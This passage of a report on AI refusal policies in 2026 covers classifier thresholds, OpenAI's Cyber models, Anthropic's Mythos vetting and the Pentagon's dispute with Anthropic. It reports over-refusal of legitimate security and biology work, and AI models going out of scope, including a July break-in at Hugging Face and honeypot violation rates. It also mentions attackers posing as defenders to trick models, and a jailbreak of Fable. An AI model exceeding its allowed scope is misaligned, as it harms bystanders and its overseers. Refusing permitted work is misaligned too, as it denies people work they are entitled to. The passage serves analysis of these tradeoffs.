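Developers reply that they often can't tell attackers from defenders. Soni and Singh reported in July that attackers in recent breaches had tricked AI models by presenting their work as legitimate defense. This also weakens the argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) that developers should offer strong security abilities widely and watch for abuse. Saxe expects attackers to avoid hosted models, where a dedicated team can spot and block them. Some attackers evidently use hosted models anyway, although Saxe could answer that monitoring is how developers catch them.

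Anthropic makes the same point about biology. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning a weapon can describe their work in much the same terms, and Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable could give such a person significant help that was not available elsewhere. Because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", the company accepted that it would frustrate legitimate biologists.

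Another defence of Fable's refusals is that critics compare the model with the wrong alternative. Anthropic did not have a precise classifier ready in June, and waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew some harmless requests would be blocked at first. Despite the complaints about secure code, Suiche agreed that it was better to start strict and relax later. This defence is good for a few months, but it gets weaker the longer professional biologists and security researchers have to wait.

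### Where to set the threshold

Both sides accept that a classifier will make mistakes, so the disagreement is mostly about which mistakes to prefer. A small example shows what the answer depends on. **All the figures in it are invented.** A developer receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 malicious ones, and its classifier sorts them into five levels of suspicion:

| Level of suspicion | Harmless requests | Malicious requests |
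|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 70,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 8 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 30 |
| 5 (highest) | 500 | 40 |

Say that each wrong refusal costs $1 in wasted time and lost business, and each wrong approval costs $200 on average, since most attempts at crime come to nothing. The cost of any policy is then:

cost = (harmless requests blocked × $1) + (malicious requests allowed × $200)

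Blocking only level 5 stops 500 harmless requests and lets 60 malicious ones through, which costs $500 + $12,000 = $12,500. Blocking levels 4 and 5 costs $3,000 + $6,000 = $9,000. Blocking level 3 as well raises the cost to $10,000 + $2,000 = $12,000. Blocking levels 4 and 5 is therefore the best choice.

Under that policy, 3,000 of the 3,070 blocked requests are harmless. Nearly everyone who complains is innocent, and the developer has still chosen the cheapest threshold. A flood of justified complaints is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is wrong. The best threshold moves when the assumptions change:

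| Malicious requests per 100,000 harmless | Cost of a wrong refusal | Cost of a wrong approval | Cheapest policy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 | $200 | Block levels 4–5 | $9,000 |
| 10 | $1 | $200 | Block level 5 | $1,700 |
| 100 | $5 | $200 | Block level 5 | $14,500 |
| 100 | $0.25 | $200 | Block levels 3–5 | $4,500 |
| 100 | $1 | $10,000 | Block levels 2–5 | $50,000 |

The developer should block less when fewer users are malicious, which is the reason to check people's identities and give the verified group a looser classifier. It should also block less when a refusal does more harm, as it does to a security team responding to an attack. It can block more when blocked requests fall back to Opus, because a mistaken block does the user little harm if Opus gives a decent answer.

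The last row resembles Anthropic's view of biology. If a wrong approval costs $100,000, the cheapest policy is to block everything, which is close to what Fable did with biology at launch. Only a better classifier helps both sides, because it moves harmless requests to lower levels without moving the malicious ones. Anthropic says its August update did some of this.

The security researchers' argument about Chinese models is in effect that the $200 is too high. That is probably true for requests that GLM can handle just as well, but not for attacks that only the strongest models can carry out.

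## Security models for vetted users: OpenAI's Cyber series and Anthropic's Mythos

A developer can safely block fewer requests when it knows that nearly everyone sending them is honest. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to assemble such a group of customers for security work by checking who applicants were and giving them a model that refused less. OpenAI trained separate models for these customers, while Anthropic mostly kept one model and changed the safeguards around it.

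### OpenAI's Cyber models, February to November 2026

OpenAI launched its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. Individuals could prove their identity through an automated check, which Willison (2026) describes as a photo of a government ID processed by the company Persona. A few organisations could also use more permissive models. On 14 April, OpenAI added higher tiers and the first model in the series, GPT-5.4-Cyber (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Since August, the scheme has had two main tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red also includes the Cyber models.

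| Model and launch | Who gets it | What it permits | What stays blocked | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models with trusted access (February) | Verified individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, finding flaws, checking repairs | Stealing credentials, hiding from defenders, deploying malware, attacking other people's systems | Identity check |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Also analysing finished programs without their source code | Anything outside legitimate security work | Further proof of being a defender, possible limits on zero data retention |
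| GPT-5.5-Cyber (May) | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Also authorised practice attacks | Many of the most advanced requests | Stronger verification, monitoring, agreed uses, sign-in that resists phishing |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (August) | Daybreak Red customers | Also finding unknown flaws and combining them into working attacks | Work on systems the customer has no permission to test | As for GPT-5.5-Cyber, plus legal attestations |
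| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | Much the same work, with more skill | As for GPT-5.6-Cyber | Single sign-on, requests only from approved networks by default |

For the last two models, most of the remaining restrictions depend on who owns the target. OpenAI enforces these restrictions largely through contracts and monitoring, although even Daybreak Red has some technical safeguards.

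Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no copy of a customer's requests or the answers. This helps security firms keep their findings confidential, but it also prevents OpenAI from searching an account's history for misuse. OpenAI warned in April that the more permissive models might come with limits on zero retention, particularly for customers who reached them through another company's platform. By late November, OpenAI let GPT-6 Cyber customers use zero retention if they set up Private Safety Processing.

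### The same requests at different access levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company's answers change with a customer's access. In one example, a user asks for a demonstration attack on a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A security team might want such an attack to check that its repair works. For an ordinary user, OpenAI flags the chat and points to the trusted-access scheme, or GPT-5.5 declines to write the attack and offers defensive help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the attack, builds a vulnerable practice server and tests the attack on the server.

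The user then asks for a test against a live web address. Even with trusted access, GPT-5.5 declines and suggests a plan for checking the organisation's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber attacks the address, which is actually a test service, gets in, and reports what it found.

Neither request mentions who owns the target or whether the owner has agreed. A model can't determine either from a web address, so to prevent unauthorized attacks, OpenAI has to rely on its earlier checks on the customer instead of on refusals.

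OpenAI described the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks", not as a significant step up in ability, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. It told most defenders to start with GPT-5.5 and trusted access, and to ask for the Cyber model only if they still ran into refusals. Arditi and colleagues had found in experiments that refusal can change while ability stays about the same, and OpenAI was now offering customers a model based on that principle.

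OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber for additional abilities as well as fewer restrictions. In June it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber for about 30 partners. CyberMaterial reports that the new version reproduced known flaws 85.6 percent of the time on the CyberGym test, compared with 81.8 percent for the preview.

### Removing the classifiers was not enough

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, at a time when, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were complaining of high refusal rates. OpenAI measured the problem with a test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of attacks or getting around a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share that each model completed:

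| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen security requests, but the share rose by only half a percentage point. Nearly all the refusals in this test therefore came from the model's own training. A developer that wants to sell help with the most sensitive work may need to train another version. Blue probably makes more difference to routine jobs like malware analysis, which classifiers often interrupt but the model itself may not refuse.

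OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be permissive, but it still failed to complete more than 40 percent of the requests. Developers seem to need more than one attempt to make a model refuse less in one field while keeping its other limits.

OpenAI wrote the test, which measures how often a model responds, not whether it should have, so a high completion rate isn't necessarily good. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past the prompts protecting a Mac's stored passwords and decrypts a browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A professional tester might need such a tool to show a client that its laptops are vulnerable, but a thief could send the same request. In May, OpenAI had said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft, among other things, for trusted users.

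GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into attacks and at finding serious new flaws, but worse on a test that included writing up the findings. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine under the standard step limit, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Outside the benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Cyber helped find two previously unknown flaws in that engine. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

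### GPT-6 Cyber and staying within scope

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the company's general model, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model that finds exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. These are OpenAI's own figures for the new model and its predecessor:

| Measure | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
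| ExploitGym tasks solved | 32.1% | 48.5% |
| Runs that went out of scope, without safety instructions | 5.51% | 0.07% |
| Runs that went out of scope, with safety instructions | Not given | 0% |
| OpenAI's rating for cybersecurity capability | High | Critical |

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber reproduce 1,724 known Linux flaws, and it developed working attacks for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the same software, developed 166. Mozilla provided some outside evidence when it classified 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber as high severity.

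GPT-6 Cyber is more capable than GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model it replaced, but a good part of the improvement probably comes from Astra, the general model it started from. Astra was already much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which GPT-5.6-Cyber started from. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with Astra is therefore a fairer test of the specialised training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps.

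The figures on how often the models exceed their scope may matter more. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives a model a difficult task and access to services made deliberately easy to break into. Any attack on those services counts as a violation. GPT-5.6-Cyber committed a violation in about one run in 18, and GPT-6 Cyber in about one in 1,400.

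The July models lacked the habit of staying within the task, but GPT-6 Cyber suggests that a developer can train this habit into a model that refuses very little. The evidence is limited because OpenAI designed both the training and the test after the same incident, and a model may behave less well when the opportunity to go beyond its task looks different.

Staying in scope also offers little protection from a dishonest customer. The researcher decides the scope, and someone who lies about owning a hospital's network could name that network as the target. Scope training mainly protects bystanders from a model that goes beyond its assigned target, so OpenAI still needs to vet users.

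OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber because it is as capable as Astra but refuses far less often. Both models are rated Critical, which means that, if suitably equipped, they can find unknown flaws and develop new attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. The rating alone did not determine who could use GPT-6 Cyber, since OpenAI released Astra to the public in September with stronger safeguards.

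### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Cyber models is Mythos, the version of Fable with looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic first launched the two together in June, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes the pair as "the same underlying model". Security customers apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program and biomedical researchers apply through a separate scheme, which suggests that approval in one field doesn't give access in the other.

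Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public at first. In April, it gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that used it to look for flaws in important software. The group originally had about 50 members, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, and Anthropic added around 150 more in June. Between April and July, members found more than 129,000 flaws, of which Anthropic classed 33,000 as high-risk, according to 정 (2026) in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*.

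Anthropic also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted users looser safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. For six months, a security professional could usually get a weaker model with relaxed safeguards but not the strongest model. The company merged the two schemes on 6 October. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work" and argued that defenders needed its most powerful models too.

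Every tier now includes Mythos, and the safeguards on it depend on the tier:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised practice attacks, developing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
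| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

The name "Mythos" is a slightly misleading guide to what a user is allowed to do. An independent researcher and a team that tests flight systems may both use Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic will block some requests from the researcher that it allows from the team.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at each level. An in-house red team (staff who test their own company's systems by attacking them) has to document its organisation's security program and show that someone with authority approves every test in advance. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over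 access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### People who get in without approval

Vetting does not stop people who get access without applying. For example, the contractors who reached Mythos Preview with an API key they should not have had were not among the customers Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing.

The account rules make more sense in light of such cases. Until 15 December, Anthropic's Defense Access customers can use only API keys that expire within seven days, and after that they can't use API keys at all. The higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off. A seven-day limit would have cut the contractors' two weeks of access roughly in half, unless they could have obtained another key.

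OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a physical security key, which attackers can't copy through phishing. Enrolling turns off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery, so a user who loses every key may lose the account. Daybreak stays off by default after approval until administrators switch it on for particular people or projects. The normal terms bar organisations from passing their access on to customers or building it into a product.

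None of these rules would stop a verified employee from misusing a legitimate account. Developers need monitoring to detect that, so both companies are reluctant to stop keeping records.

Unvetted users might also gain access to these capabilities through the public model. Because Fable and Mythos share weights, someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may get much of what a Mythos customer had to apply for. This possibility led to the US government's export controls in June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when both models returned, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in question in more than 99 percent of cases. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber as a separate model but has a similar problem, because Astra is almost as capable. However, a jailbreak of Astra would have to overcome its trained refusals as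 well as its classifiers.

### What permission costs

OpenAI charges extra for its Cyber models. In August, Park reported that Daybreak Red cost $75 per million output tokens (word-pieces), compared with $30 for Daybreak Blue. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, which TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) describes as well above the prices of OpenAI's general GPT-6 models. Anthropic charges $8 for input and $40 for output for Mythos 5.2, the same as for Fable 5.2.

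Park asks whether OpenAI's premium reflects the usefulness of the output or the liability that comes with it. In the August tests, Red did worse than Sol on two of the four ability tests OpenAI described, yet its output cost two and a half times as much, so customers were presumably also paying in part for the permission. OpenAI also has to recover the cost of training and supervising a specialised model for a small market. Anthropic has to pay for vetting but has no separate model to train, which may explain why it can charge one price.

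This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to keep its permissive models distinct from its public ones, since customers would be unlikely to pay a premium for them if Astra refused as little. But both companies also limit sales in ways that suggest revenue is not their main aim. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. Anthropic caps the number of approved users in its higher tiers, and a security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells.

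### Competition and caution

GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared a week after Mythos Preview, and Willison called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* later described the Daybreak initiative as a direct challenge to Anthropic's tightly restricted model.

OpenAI encouraged comparisons between its release and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, only about 40 organisations then had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams access to its cyber tools. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody "should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

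The timing is weaker evidence of a competitive response than it looks. OpenAI had opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Mythos Preview, and a company is unlikely to plan, train and test a new variant in a week. Competition could well have affected the date of the announcement and how OpenAI presented it, but it doesn't explain why the scheme existed.

OpenAI said that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so it should check users and give access to as many legitimate defenders as possible. It also wanted practice before it released stronger models. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. Its June account of the Glasswing expansion said that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. A week later it released Fable 5,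 with deliberately cautious safeguards that passed some harmless requests to a weaker model. That caution fits Anthropic's earlier statements that it is difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, though the speed of the change is a little surprising.

The companies' actions over the following months are better evidence of their reasons than their statements in April. OpenAI, which had objected to picking winners, limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers at launch. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Anthropic widened access instead, and since October even individuals on paid plans can apply for a version of Mythos.

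By November, the two schemes looked much more alike than they had in April. Competition could have caused this, because Anthropic risked losing defenders to OpenAI, which admitted more of them. Caution better explains OpenAI's side, because a company that cared only about beating Mythos would not have become stricter as its own models improved. Google did something similar in September, when it offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

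### Independent maintainers

Large companies depend heavily on open-source software, and volunteers or very small teams maintain much of it. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts but not these maintainers, who lack corporate security budgets and still have to deal with whatever the automated tools discover. O'Shei still thinks restricting the model is a practical way to buy time, but worries about who benefits from that time.

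In April, OpenAI promised to serve "legitimate actors large and small" and to decide access by objective criteria and automated checks rather than case by case. It also offers maintainers help that doesn't depend on the Cyber models. It had given free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects by then, and selected maintainers of critical projects can get credits and conditional access to Codex Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes repairs.

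That only partly answers the objection. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue but, with a few exceptions, not for Daybreak Red, and Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on Astra. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can get help analysing a reported flaw, but can't apply alone for the model that is best at showing whether an attacker could exploit it. A large bank that uses the same program can apply for that model. The rule has a rationale, since OpenAI can check a company more thoroughly than a stranger, but it still favours large organisations.

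Anthropic's scheme is somewhat more favourable to maintainers. They can apply as individuals for Defense Access, which includes Mythos and allows them to confirm that a flaw is real, but not to develop exploits. A small testing firm without recognised credentials can apply for Red Team Access if it has at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old, so someone who works alone is ineligible.

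However, most maintainers may need help dealing with reported flaws more than they need access to a permissive model. When a maintainer receives 50 reports of possible flaws, somebody has to confirm them, write the repairs and check that nothing else breaks. Public models can already do some of that work. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough. It began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, including proposed repairs. Anthropic had already promised $35 million in credits to organisations working on open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits pay for more use of Claude, but a tired volunteer may mostly need another person to read the results.

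## Military customers: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A large government that buys AI models can put more pressure on a developer than any bank or security firm. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shut Anthropic out of its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The dispute was mostly about the contract and only partly about what the model itself would refuse.

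### Three different requests

An intelligence analyst might give a model a stolen document, marked secret, about a foreign army's rockets. The model may refuse to summarise the document because it looks like leaked material about weapons. The analyst's agency could then ask the developer for a model that refuses less.

Even if the model complies, the contract may forbid what the analyst wants to do next, such as searching millions of Americans' phone records for anyone who knew the document's author. The agency would need a looser usage policy to do that, which lawyers can write without changing the model.

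A military agency can't rely on a model if the developer can switch it off or train the next version to refuse work that the current one accepts. The agency might therefore want a model that the developer can't change or withdraw.

A developer can grant any of these requests without the others. A contract that allows every lawful use does not remove refusals the model learned in training, and a model on a sealed military network may still refuse.

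### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, in June 2025. The models can run in top secret settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. On that description, Claude Gov is a permissive model, unlike the helpful-only snapshots Anthropic keeps for testing. The announcement gives no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how much less the models refuse.

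Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses in training to shape Claude's character, covers only its general-access models. The company says some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". It doesn't name Claude Gov as one of them, but only people who work in classified settings can use it, so the constitution is a poor guide to how that model behaves.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after delivering it. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.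 It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban.

Before the dispute began, the Pentagon already had a model that refused fewer requests and that its supplier couldn't switch off. Commercial security customers have less freedom because developers usually keep monitoring them after verifying their identity.

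Government lawyers complained in court about refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Judge Rita Lin found nothing to suggest the agency was unhappy with the result.

### The dispute over two limits

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

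Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mainly practical reasons. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them.

In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general rule in an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). The strategy also barred models whose ideological "tuning" gets in the way of truthful answers, so its demands cover training as well as contracts.

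Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing defence supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

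Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified it, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

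In a March statement, Anthropic said that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. But Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation might see that as close to a veto. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a company creates uncertainty when it supplies critical AI and reserves control over lawful military uses.

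### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Lin set aside the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

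Lin found serious faults in the procedure as well. The Pentagon never explained which milder measures it had considered. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older, narrower law. The rulings are compatible as readings of two statutes but harder to reconcile on free speech, because the appeals majority found that the Pentagon acted over a refused contract term, not over Anthropic's views.

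The appeals ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain for now. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small number to generalise from.

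### Why training counted as a security risk

Under the 2018 law, a supply-chain risk exists if anyone, not only an adversary, could "manipulate" how a product is built or runs in order to "deny" the government its use. The appeals majority thought Anthropic's control over Claude fitted this description. It did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, training a model to refuse a military task could count as a supply-chain risk even if the developer announces the refusal in advance and has good reasons for it.

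Anthropic answered that it had no back door or kill switch. The evidence in Lin's court supported this. A delivered Claude model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it. The government also changed its argument. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later his second declaration discussed only the risks from new versions.

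The appeals majority considered new versions enough, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains one and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that wants the best models must keep accepting whatever behaviour the developer trains into them.

The majority is right about where refusals come from. The Pentagon and its contractors test each version before using it, which should catch the obvious changes, but a refusal could still appear in a situation nobody had tested. That is true of every developer's models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the Pentagon's loss of trust in Anthropic.

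Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion and deception. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols.

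OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it was not providing "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models. The Pentagon would access the models only through the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs. OpenAI would not install the models on edge devices (hardware in the field), where someone could use them in autonomous weapons. CDO Magazine (2026) adds that the terms prohibit domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency need a separate contract.

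| What a government may want | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | Refuses less with classified material | No models without safety training |
| A looser contract | Looser than the public policy, with two bans | All lawful purposes, with stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| A model the supplier can't change or withdraw | Anthropic can't alter a delivered model but trains each new one | OpenAI runs the safeguards and can update them |

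OpenAI's statement still allows it to give the Pentagon a model that refuses less than the public version, since such a model can have safety training, as OpenAI's own Cyber models do. The company also kept full discretion over its safeguards, so it could presumably loosen them. The announcement contains no evidence that it has done so.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal post that leaked to the press. He later apologised for the post. His argument about surveillance does apply to OpenAI's contract, because a limit that depends on current law won't stop anything the law has failed to anticipate. But if OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more practical control than Anthropic had with its two written bans, because it can change a classifier while the military is using the model.

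That is closer to the influence the appeals majority treated as a risk, but the Pentagon agreed to it. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon objected more to a supplier claiming the right to refuse than to one having the technical means to refuse. This is an inference from the published terms, and the rest of the contract might support a different explanation.

The conclusion is more tentative for Google and xAI, which also sell AI to the Pentagon. Hegseth's January rule applies to all AI contracts, so any contracts the two companies have signed since then should allow every lawful use. Hegseth also told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Neither fact shows whether Google's or xAI's military models refuse less than their public ones, or who runs the safeguards.

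### How much pressure a government can apply

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told Lin's court that the full set of government measures could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, including at least half of what it earned from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It said more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about being associated with the company. The government did not rebut these figures, which are Anthropic's own. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the appeals court, weighing an emergency request in April, had seen only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

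A military customer's power over a developer seems to come less from what it pays than from its ability to scare away other customers. Other parts of the government have added to the pressure. In June, Trump directed agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

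A draft rule for civilian agencies went further than the Pentagon's "any lawful use" wording. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, proposed in March that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's discretionary policies. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) predicts that this would restrict filters and other guardrails beyond those the law requires. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* adds that the clause would override a supplier's terms of service. A developer could hardly comply with its ordinary public model, so a similar final rule would give it a strong reason to build a separate government version with fewer refusals.

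Some employees would object. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers could expect to pick up some of its business. The brief doesn't show that either company changed its terms as a result.

The effect on reputation is harder to measure. Anthropic told Lin's court that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Government lawyers argued that the company had suffered little harm, citing the rise in its valuation since the dispute. If they were right, investors didn't punish Anthropic for refusing. But Lin had blocked the measures in March, so the rise is weak evidence of what a full ban would have cost.

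A developer that supplies a classified network also knows much less about how its model is used. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and asking about it turned out to be risky. When Michael argued for the designation, he cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still treated the question as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working.

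## Adult content: OpenAI's adult mode and xAI's Grok

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have each tried to give consumers a chatbot that refuses fewer sexual requests. OpenAI planned to offer adults written erotica but shelved the feature before launch. xAI released image tools with few limits, and people used them to digitally undress women and children in photographs.

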